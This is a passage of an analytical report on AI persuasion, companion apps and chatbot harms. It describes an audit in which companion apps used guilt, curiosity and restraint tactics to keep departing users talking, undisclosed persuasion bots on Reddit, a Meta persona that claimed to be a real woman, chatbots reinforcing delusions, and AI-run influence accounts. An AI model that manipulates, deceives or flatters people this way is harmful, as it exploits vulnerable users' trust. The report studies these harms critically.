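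The moderators asked the university to block publication. Its ethics commission at first replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because they were important and the risks were minimal. After the outcry, the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to the university, quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The lead researcher received a formal warning. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations the ethics committee made before the study.

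As a result, the best-known figures about AI persuasion on social media come from a short summary. Other scientists have no full paper to check, so the figures deserve less weight than their fame suggests.

The researchers defended the experiment by saying that people would have behaved differently if they had known about the AI, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The first point is true of much research on deception. But Velez and colleagues also studied covert persuasion, and they asked for consent. Their participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but not what it would be about. This may have made them more guarded, which is a scientific drawback, but a modest one compared with having no publishable result.

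Individual consent would not have resolved every concern about the Reddit experiment, because it also affected people who never replied to a bot. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University pointed out that the forum depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. The moderators, who can speak for the forum in a way that no single member can, said they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. They contrasted the Zurich experiment with OpenAI's tests of its models' persuasiveness, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and no unwitting participants. Such tests are safer, but they can't show whether the person who wrote the post would have changed their mind.

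People had posted their comments in public, but they had not agreed to let software work out their ethnicity and politics from them. The data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich told Swissinfo that this profiling might have broken the law. The university's ethics committee has said it will review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin.

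## What companion apps do and what their users report

Researchers can study commercial chatbots without deceiving anyone by having software play the user. This method shows what a product does, but not how it affects people. To study those effects, researchers rely mostly on companies' own records and users' self-reports. All of this evidence concerns conversational agents, mostly text-based ones. Some companion apps also have a face or a voice, but none of these studies isolates the effect of either.

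### Saying goodbye to six apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues used software to study how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell such as "gtg", and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A farewell signals that the user is about to close the app, while the app can still respond.

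The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, chatting with a companion for four exchanges and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times for each app, starting a new conversation each time so that the companion would not remember earlier goodbyes. Two of them read all 1,200 replies and grouped the manipulative ones under six tactics.

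| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is too soon to leave | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
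| Restraining the user | The companion describes grabbing the user by the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

(Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

The best-known result is that companion apps responded manipulatively to 37% of goodbyes. This figure is based on 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from five apps. It excludes the sixth app studied, Flourish, a wellbeing app that gave no manipulative replies out of 200. Including Flourish would lower the rate to 31%. Among the other five, the rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai.

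Some replies in the largest category are hard to distinguish from ordinary politeness, since a friend might also say "You're leaving already?" But even without that category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies used another tactic.

The audit can't show why the apps behave like this. Developers may have written instructions to keep people talking, or training on engagement may have produced the behaviour without anyone asking for it. On Character.ai, users also create many of the characters, so a possessive reply may reflect how a user wrote the character. Money is probably part of the explanation, because all the apps except Flourish sold premium extras at the time. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Chai carried advertising, as PolyBuzz and Talkie did, and its rate was far lower than theirs. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship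 with the user.

### Why people stayed after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues next tested five of the tactics on American adults. (The paper's summary lists 3,300 participants, but the three experiments add up to nearly 3,500.) In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then sent it a goodbye message. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the manipulative replies from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment, in which 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and imagined using the app.

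| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed (seconds) | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something they will miss | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Too soon to leave | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Leaving hurts the companion | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking for longer. The paper's claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. They sent 3.37 more than the control group, which received a neutral goodbye and averaged 0.23. The difference is over 14 times the control group's average, mainly because that average is so low. The hint also kept people talking to Jessie for an extra 82 seconds.

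People stayed because the hint made them curious or the other tactics provoked them into short, irritated replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. More than 40% of people replied politely. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

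Guilt did not explain any of the effects. The researchers had doubted that it would, because guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and these conversations were brief and one-off. The hint worked without an existing relationship, and in a second experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

The neutral reply wished people "a calm and peaceful day", which ends a conversation, whereas "I want to say one more thing" leaves it open. Perhaps any reply that left the conversation open would have kept people chatting, even a friendly question about their evening plans. Comparison with a control group that received such a question would show how much of the effect depends on emotional manipulation.

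The tactics can also harm companies. People who read the exchanges thought all five more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The restraining and needy replies made them more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and say the company deserved to be sued. The hint had none of these effects, although it had kept people talking the longest. A company that judged its goodbyes by time spent and complaints would therefore have good reason to use the hint.

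### Emotional conversations in company records

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, can study real conversations on a scale that no outside researcher can match, and both publish summaries. They make general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps, and emotional conversations are a small share of use in their figures. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers classed 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT as about relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional, a category that included coaching and counselling as well as companionship.

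The companies count messages or conversations, while surveys count people, so these figures can be consistent with the AI Security Institute's finding that a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. Someone who sends ChatGPT 300 messages about spreadsheets and six about a break-up has devoted about 2% of their messages to personal matters, but can truthfully say in a survey that they have used AI for emotional support.

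OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of charts covering messages up to September 2026, divides ChatGPT use into asking, doing and expressing. The share of "expressing" messages would be a poor measure of how many people lean on ChatGPT for comfort, because the category covers only messages in which people state views or feelings without wanting information or action. Someone who asks how to get through a divorce falls under "asking". Anthropic acknowledges a similar difficulty in its notes on methods. A single conversation about a bad job might include advice about a colleague, career coaching and signs of serious burnout.

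### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, looked for something more worrying than emotional use in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The Decoder reports that the conversations came from a single week in December 2025. The researchers used an AI model to read them through Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues built at Anthropic to find patterns across millions of conversations without staff having to read them.

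The researchers searched for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to put jobs before wildlife when they care more about wildlife. It could distort their actions by writing a letter to the council that they send without noticing that it misstates their view.

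The most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude agreed with people who believed that others were persecuting them. In others, it called someone's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Some users had it write their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

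The study measures potential harm because transcripts seldom record what people did next. But some users said they had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Many had asked for this help, and handing over a decision isn't always a mistake. The researchers are concerned about people who act in ways that don't reflect what they believe or value.

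In a separate collection of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort judgement received a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a reward model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the riskier ones higher. This is further evidence that training on users' approval can work against their interests.

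Such conversations also became more common in the rated collection between late 2024 and late 2025. It isn't clear why. Claude may have changed, people may have come to trust it with more personal matters, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Political questions before the 2026 midterms

Company records also show how often people discuss politics with a chatbot, which could then influence their views, though the figure depends on what counts as political. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic makes public, found that about 0.5% of American conversations in April and May 2026 were mainly about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives 5.75% for a week in the run-up to the elections, because it includes any conversation that touches on politics,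 public policy or social issues. It gives only 0.51% for conversations about elections or voting, close to the 0.7% that Velez and colleagues found among the users of their own chatbot.

Political conversations become more common when people are about to vote. In eight states that held primaries in May, their share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states that voted later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting.

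People rarely ask Claude how to vote. In the October analysis, such requests made up about 0.01% of conversations. Claude sometimes answers them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a case in which Claude recommended voting for Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, over a member of the city council. In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while most ended in an explanation or a summary.

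Voters who ask a chatbot only where the candidates stand could still come away with a different preference, because in experiments with single conversations, chatbots changed people's minds mostly by giving them information. Anthropic also reports that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. Most voters know little about these, so a chatbot's answer may have more influence there than in a race for governor, though usage figures don't measure that influence.

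### What outsiders cannot check

Independent researchers cannot read the conversations behind any of these company figures or reclassify them using a different definition of "emotional" or "political". The companies decide what to count and what to publish. They check their software's classifications against human judgement, but privacy limits which conversations they can use. In its study of emotional use, for instance, Anthropic ran this check only on conversations that users had agreed to share, such as those sent with feedback or a bug report. These may differ from the conversations that users keep private.

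Public collections of chats avoid this problem, but none of the three used in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a random sample of AI use. Researchers can use them to learn what kinds of political questions people ask, but not how common those questions are.

Records are even scarcer for companion apps. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *How AI Companionship Develops* that there are relatively few studies of people who use popular apps because researchers have limited access to the apps' data. The most detailed published records therefore come from services that people use mainly for purposes other than companionship.

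### What users say about their companions

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Some had used companion apps such as Replika, and others had used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Twelve also shared screenshots of important moments in the relationship.

Most of them thought the relationship had been good for them. One woman's companion kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people, which she said helped her make friends when she started college. Another had learned to tell a partner she was upset instead of keeping it to herself. A third took her medication more reliably. A man who saw a therapist twice a week used his companions to recover from autistic meltdowns between appointments. Several said they could talk about their problems without feeling they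 were imposing on their friends.

A trial that measures average loneliness could easily miss benefits like these. If a companion helps a few people a great deal and does nothing for the rest, the average will hardly move.

The same people also described harms. One skipped classes to chat, and another called the relationship "an addiction that keeps me coming back". Seven had broken up with their companion, and five of those had gone back. One woman had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Four people wondered, or firmly believed, that they and their companion could one day be together outside the chat, in this life or after death.

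Sometimes it's hard to say whether an effect was good or bad. One man said his companion had helped him stop taking anxiety medication and give up therapy. He was pleased, but the study included no clinical assessment of whether he was right to stop. Another participant used a possessive companion that a stranger had based on a character from a novel. She disliked its behaviour, but said it had taught her what to avoid in a boyfriend.

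Larger surveys are more useful for judging how common these experiences are than a study of sixteen volunteers, many of them from online communities devoted to AI companions. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) used survey answers to sort 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more connected and cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in how lonely they were. People can apparently get real comfort from a companion and remain about as lonely as before, which is also what the longer randomised trials suggest.

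Some of what surveys attribute to a particular app may come from the user, if people who readily bond with one chatbot also bond with the next. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 people about their own AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for a month. How people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the generic chatbot, and the two impressions began to converge from the third week.

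### Two obstacles to finding the cause

Surveys often find that people who use AI companions heavily are lonelier or less happy than others. Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion, so the companions did not necessarily cause the difference.

Companion app users can be lonelier than non-users even if the app helps them, because they may have been lonelier to begin with. For example, if people who average 70 out of 100 for loneliness download an app and their average falls to 60, a survey would still find them 15 points lonelier than non-users who average 45. A newspaper might then wrongly report that the app causes loneliness. The interviews suggest that loneliness could lead people to these apps. Several participants in Chen and Hiniker's study had turned to AI after a break-up, during exams or when they had nobody to talk to, and some lost interest once things improved.

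Following the same people over time helps, but some of them drop out, which can distort the results. For example, half of a group of 100 users might score 40 for wellbeing and the other half 60, for an average of 50. Even if nobody changes over the next year, the average will rise to 60 if the unhappy half skips the second survey, and the app will seem to have helped. If the happy half drops out instead, the average will fall to 40 and the app will seem harmful.

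### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* reports the longest of these follow-ups, in which the researchers faced both problems. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the others had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them.

Happier people were more likely to drop out, although the usual concern is that unhappy people will. Someone whose wellbeing was one standard deviation above average at the start had about 27% lower odds of returning than an otherwise similar person with average wellbeing. Heavy users were also less likely to return. The researchers used people's first answers to estimate how likely each was to return, and adjusted the results accordingly. This reduces the bias from dropout but can't correct for differences that the first survey didn't measure.

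Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. The rest tended to keep their habits. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship and confide in it a year later, even after accounting for whether companionship had been their main reason for using it. Apparently, someone who starts by playing with fictional characters can come to rely on them for company.

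How intensively people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. The researchers found a link only through the people who were still using it heavily. These people had slightly lower wellbeing and spent less time with others in person. In the researchers' model, using the chatbot more intensively by one standard deviation went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. Each standard deviation of time with other people went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the difference that the model attributes to lost human contact:

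0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The researchers interpret this as a sign that companions displace human contact and so lower wellbeing. Even if they are right, the average effect is tiny. The study also can't show that they are right, because it measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who became depressed in the spring might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to Character.AI in the summer, and the figures would look the same. Measuring all three at three or more points in time would help to establish which changed first.

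If heavy use of Character.AI typically made adults much less happy within a year, even this study's imperfect data would probably have shown stronger signs of it. The data are less useful for detecting rare but serious harms, because an average can hide these, as well as large benefits to a few people.

### Teenagers

Teenagers were not eligible for the Character.AI study, and most of what researchers know about their use of companions comes from single surveys. The most detailed is probably Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to the summary in *Living with AI Companions*, roughly three quarters had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of all the teenagers surveyed used companions for social interaction or relationships, such as friendship, romance or practising conversation. About a third of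 users found talking to a companion at least as satisfying as talking to a friend, though most users still spent more time with their friends than with AI.

These answers describe habits and opinions at one moment, so they can't show whether companions make teenagers lonelier or help the lonely ones cope.

Romance is harder to measure, partly because teenagers may be embarrassed to admit it. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, in which about one in five high-school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who have had such a relationship themselves could be much lower. If one student in a class of 25 has an AI boyfriend and four classmates know about it, five of the 25 will say yes.

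## Lawsuits, individual cases and influence campaigns

Cases of serious harm come to light one at a time, when relatives, doctors, lawyers or journalists read the conversations. Almost all the documented cases involve text chatbots. Invented personas with faces appear mainly in deliberate influence campaigns, and nobody seems to have documented serious harm from an avatar that adapts its face to the viewer.

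### How much one case can prove

A well-documented case can prove that a harm is possible. For example, a transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, and the dates on the messages show how it unfolded. But one case can't show how often this happens, or what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Some rough arithmetic shows why the second problem matters. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and about 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT users die at the same rate, the expected number of deaths among them is

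800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. So the bare fact that someone who died had been using a chatbot is very weak evidence against it. What the chatbot wrote to them is much better evidence. The same arithmetic gives no comfort to the companies, though. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by a tenth, it would cause or prevent about 7,200 deaths a year, and a few dozen lawsuits could not reveal which.

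Lawsuits also show only one side. Families sue over deaths, and nobody sues because a chatbot talked their son into phoning a helpline.

### The Garcia case and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that his long, intimate conversations with the chatbots led to his death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

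In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the plaintiff's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so the order was not a finding about why he died. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app company's summary of court records, reports that the judge was not prepared, at that point, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, which the US constitution protects. It also reports that she held the app to be a product as far as the claims concerned defects in it, such as a lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

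Under the distinction between defects and ideas, a family can more easily sue over an app letting a child in than over a character persuading the child to do something.

The two sides in Garcia's case agreed on a settlement in principle in January 2026, and she formally dropped the suit on 15 October, so no judge or jury weighed the transcripts. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same month. The court record doesn't include the terms of Garcia's settlement.

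Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy three days earlier. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company also blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy is not evidence that the lawsuits had merit. In November a court approved rules for selling the business, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

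Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI. A less redacted version of the complaint, released in October 2026, describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or hurt themselves. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce this behaviour and couldn't. But the company had added safety measures in the meantime, so the test is weak evidence of what the app did in 2025.

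### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the newer suits concern ChatGPT. The best known was filed by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in California in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that it became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a court filing in November 2025, the company said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still, on other occasions, write something that makes matters worse. A jury would have to decide which replies mattered without knowing what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT.

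A more recent case shows how hard it is to infer influence from a transcript. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide, and his father, Charbel, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. Charbel believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. According to the broadcaster KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel said that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of one of his paintings that the flourishing mind suffers among people.

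The painting suggests that the conversations and the boy's own thinking were connected, but it doesn't show which came first. He might have brought the idea to ChatGPT, ChatGPT might have brought it to him, or each might have built on the other's words until the idea took over. The order of the messages, unlike a word count, could help show which happened.

The suit is one of 33 that California courts are handling together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The suits allege different kinds of harm, and not all of them involve attachment to a chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on another California suit, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that she died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. If her parents are right,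 the danger lay in trusting the chatbot's expertise.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI falsely told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to make them dependent. With these arguments, the states can focus on what OpenAI knew and what it told customers, and they have less need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

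By late October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, on Moen's count.

### A persona that invited a man to visit

The chatbot's role is easier to trace in the death of Thongbue Wongbandue. He was 76, lived in New Jersey, and had had difficulty thinking clearly since a stroke. In March 2025 he was exchanging messages on Facebook with "Big sis Billie", a later version of an AI character that Meta launched in 2023 with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Reuters journalists read the whole conversation and published their account that August.

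The chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was a real woman, gave him an address in New York and invited him to visit. His family tried to stop him from going. He fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. A notice in the chat had warned that the messages were generated by AI.

His only reason to travel that evening was the invitation, which is in the transcript, though he might have fallen on some other day anyway. The influence was also manipulation by any definition, because it relied on a lie about who was speaking. Meta did not comment on his death to Reuters, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Months later, the journalists found that the persona was still flirting and suggesting meetings.

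### Delusions in the clinic

Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during conversations with chatbots. Journalists call this "AI psychosis", though it isn't a recognised diagnosis.

Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published one of the most detailed reports in 2025. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. After about 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. The chatbot at first said it could not replace him. As she persisted, it told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. She went into hospital believing she could talk to her brother. She recovered with medication but relapsed about three months later, after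 stopping the antipsychotic, sleeping badly and returning to ChatGPT.

Pierre's team had the patient's chat logs, which most doctors don't have. The logs show that the chatbot encouraged her delusion, but not whether it caused it, because she was also grieving, short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, any of which might have contributed. The order of events is also unclear, because someone who is already becoming manic may stay up all night writing to a chatbot.

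In July 2026 a California man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking and that this led to a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). He already had the illness, so his claim is that the chatbot made an episode worse.

Two figures give a rough sense of scale, though neither measures how many people chatbots have made ill. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because staff rarely ask about chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Most of them may have been ill anyway, since people with psychosis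 use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else.

### When a company changes a companion

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, stopped the app's companions from taking part in erotic role play, an early example of a software update distressing users. Users complained that partners they had known for years had turned cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka restored the feature to existing customers the following month.

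De Freitas and other colleagues later studied the reaction. Many users felt that the companion's identity had changed, and those users were more likely to write as if they were in mourning. The posts came from a forum that attracted the most devoted users, so they don't show how the typical customer felt.

OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts by people who wanted the model back and found two main reasons. Some had built their work around it, and others had lost something they regarded as a companion. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That is still several hundred thousand people.

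The distress in both cases is well documented, although nobody seems to have followed the grieving users long enough to learn how many recovered. GPT-4o is also the model in several of the lawsuits and in Pierre's case report, so OpenAI was under pressure both from families who thought the model dangerous and from users who begged to keep it. When a company makes a companion less flattering for safety reasons, some of the people it is protecting will probably grieve.

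### Grok and South Africa

Someone at xAI, which makes Grok, apparently tried to change people's opinions, which none of these other companies appears to have set out to do. In May 2025, Grok made unprompted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish those instructions and to monitor Grok around the clock.

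xAI did not name the person responsible for the change. Its owner, Elon Musk, had often made similar claims, which made people suspicious but isn't evidence that he ordered the change. A South African court had dismissed the idea of a white genocide as "clearly imagined" three months earlier.

Nobody measured whether the replies changed readers' minds. The incident shows that one person with access can change what a popular chatbot says to everyone within hours. People noticed the change because it was so crude. A more patient employee might have gone largely unnoticed, like the covert chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, but would probably have had as little effect on opinion as that chatbot did.

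### Invented people and hired ones

In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that used its AI model Claude to manage more than 100 fake political accounts on Facebook and X, apparently for paying clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and decided when each account should like, share or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

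Commercial interests may have used the same tactic. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that anonymous accounts posting stock phrases have changed anyone's mind.

Some operators have gone back to using real people on camera. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes "ghost creators", actors paid to read AI-written scripts. Their sensational, nearly identical videos attack the Democratic Party and have reached millions of viewers.

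This reverses the arrangement behind Miquela, whose face is artificial and whose words came from people. It may well work better for a propagandist. In pooled experiments, people liked human influencers more than virtual ones, and a hired actor doesn't have the strange smile that can puzzle viewers. Software that detects synthetic images would also not flag the videos. The videos can be identified because different people say almost the same thing in them, but a viewer who sees only one can't notice that. Their millions of views show that people received the message, but nobody has published evidence on how many accepted it.

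### Campaigns that AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes violence or a change in government policy). Tadepalli notes that some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

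More recent disclosures show propagandists using AI for office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to write articles. DiResta writes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but that its effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

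The best evidence on the quality of AI-written propaganda comes from a 2025 study by Morgan Wack and colleagues, which examined a propaganda site with links to Russia before and after it began using AI to write articles. AI helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. It is unknown whether the site's actual readers believed any of them.

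### Why isn't the persuasion visible?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, someone would have noticed by now. His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that they had not worked very well. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

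This evidence is weaker than it looks. An AI-generated advertisement is an ordinary advertisement that cost less to make, whereas the large effects in experiments came from conversations. The last polls would already have reflected any voters the advertisements had won over by then. Polls are also wrong for many reasons, so a half-point gain for Republicans could easily be hidden by a four-point error in the other direction.

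His example of text-message chatbots is closer to the experiments. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters targeted.

Suppose that these conversations won over 5% of everyone who replied. That was the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured for a policy on tuition fees, and candidates are probably harder to sell. The campaign would gain

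1,700 × 0.05 = 85 votes

for every 100,000 people it texted, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. No poll could detect that. The experiments and the missing swing are therefore compatible, and Tadepalli is probably right to blame the difficulty of getting people's attention, as Simon did.

Some people reply that effective AI persuasion exists but is hidden. AI companies can disclose only the campaigns they detect, and they can't detect a group running a downloaded model on its own computers. Clumsy operations are therefore probably overrepresented in the published record. The bots that researchers from Zurich ran on Reddit went undetected for months. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes that experiment seriously partly because the bots lied, as real manipulators would. The bots ranked around the 98th percentile of the forum's users, while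 GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th in OpenAI's tests with similar posts. Linch points out that ordinary tests may therefore underestimate what the models can do.

But hired raters judged the arguments in OpenAI's tests, and the forum's users judged those on Reddit, so the two percentiles measure different things. Linch's conclusion is also closer to Tadepalli's than this argument suggests. After weighing the small visible impact against the experiments, Linch rates AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and that of an average professional. That rating covers much more than debating, including building relationships and attracting attention.

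Another reply is that few people have seriously tried. Only a handful of campaigns seem to have used chatbots to talk to voters, and the models that beat champion debaters are recent. This explanation is plausible for political parties, which tend to repeat what worked last time, but less convincing for Russia and Iran, which have had strong motives and capable models for several years.

Another possibility is that nobody has measured the effects properly. Human campaigning hardly shows up in election results either. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, advertising and post in American elections, and their best estimate of the effect on how people voted in general elections was zero. If AI persuasion has no visible effect on election results, it may simply work as poorly as other campaigning. Shopping could be different, but companies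 that test sales chatbots have little reason to publish the results. Tadepalli's argument covers only politics and social media, not AI companions that people talk to every night. The deaths and delusions suggest that a few people are most at risk from these companions.

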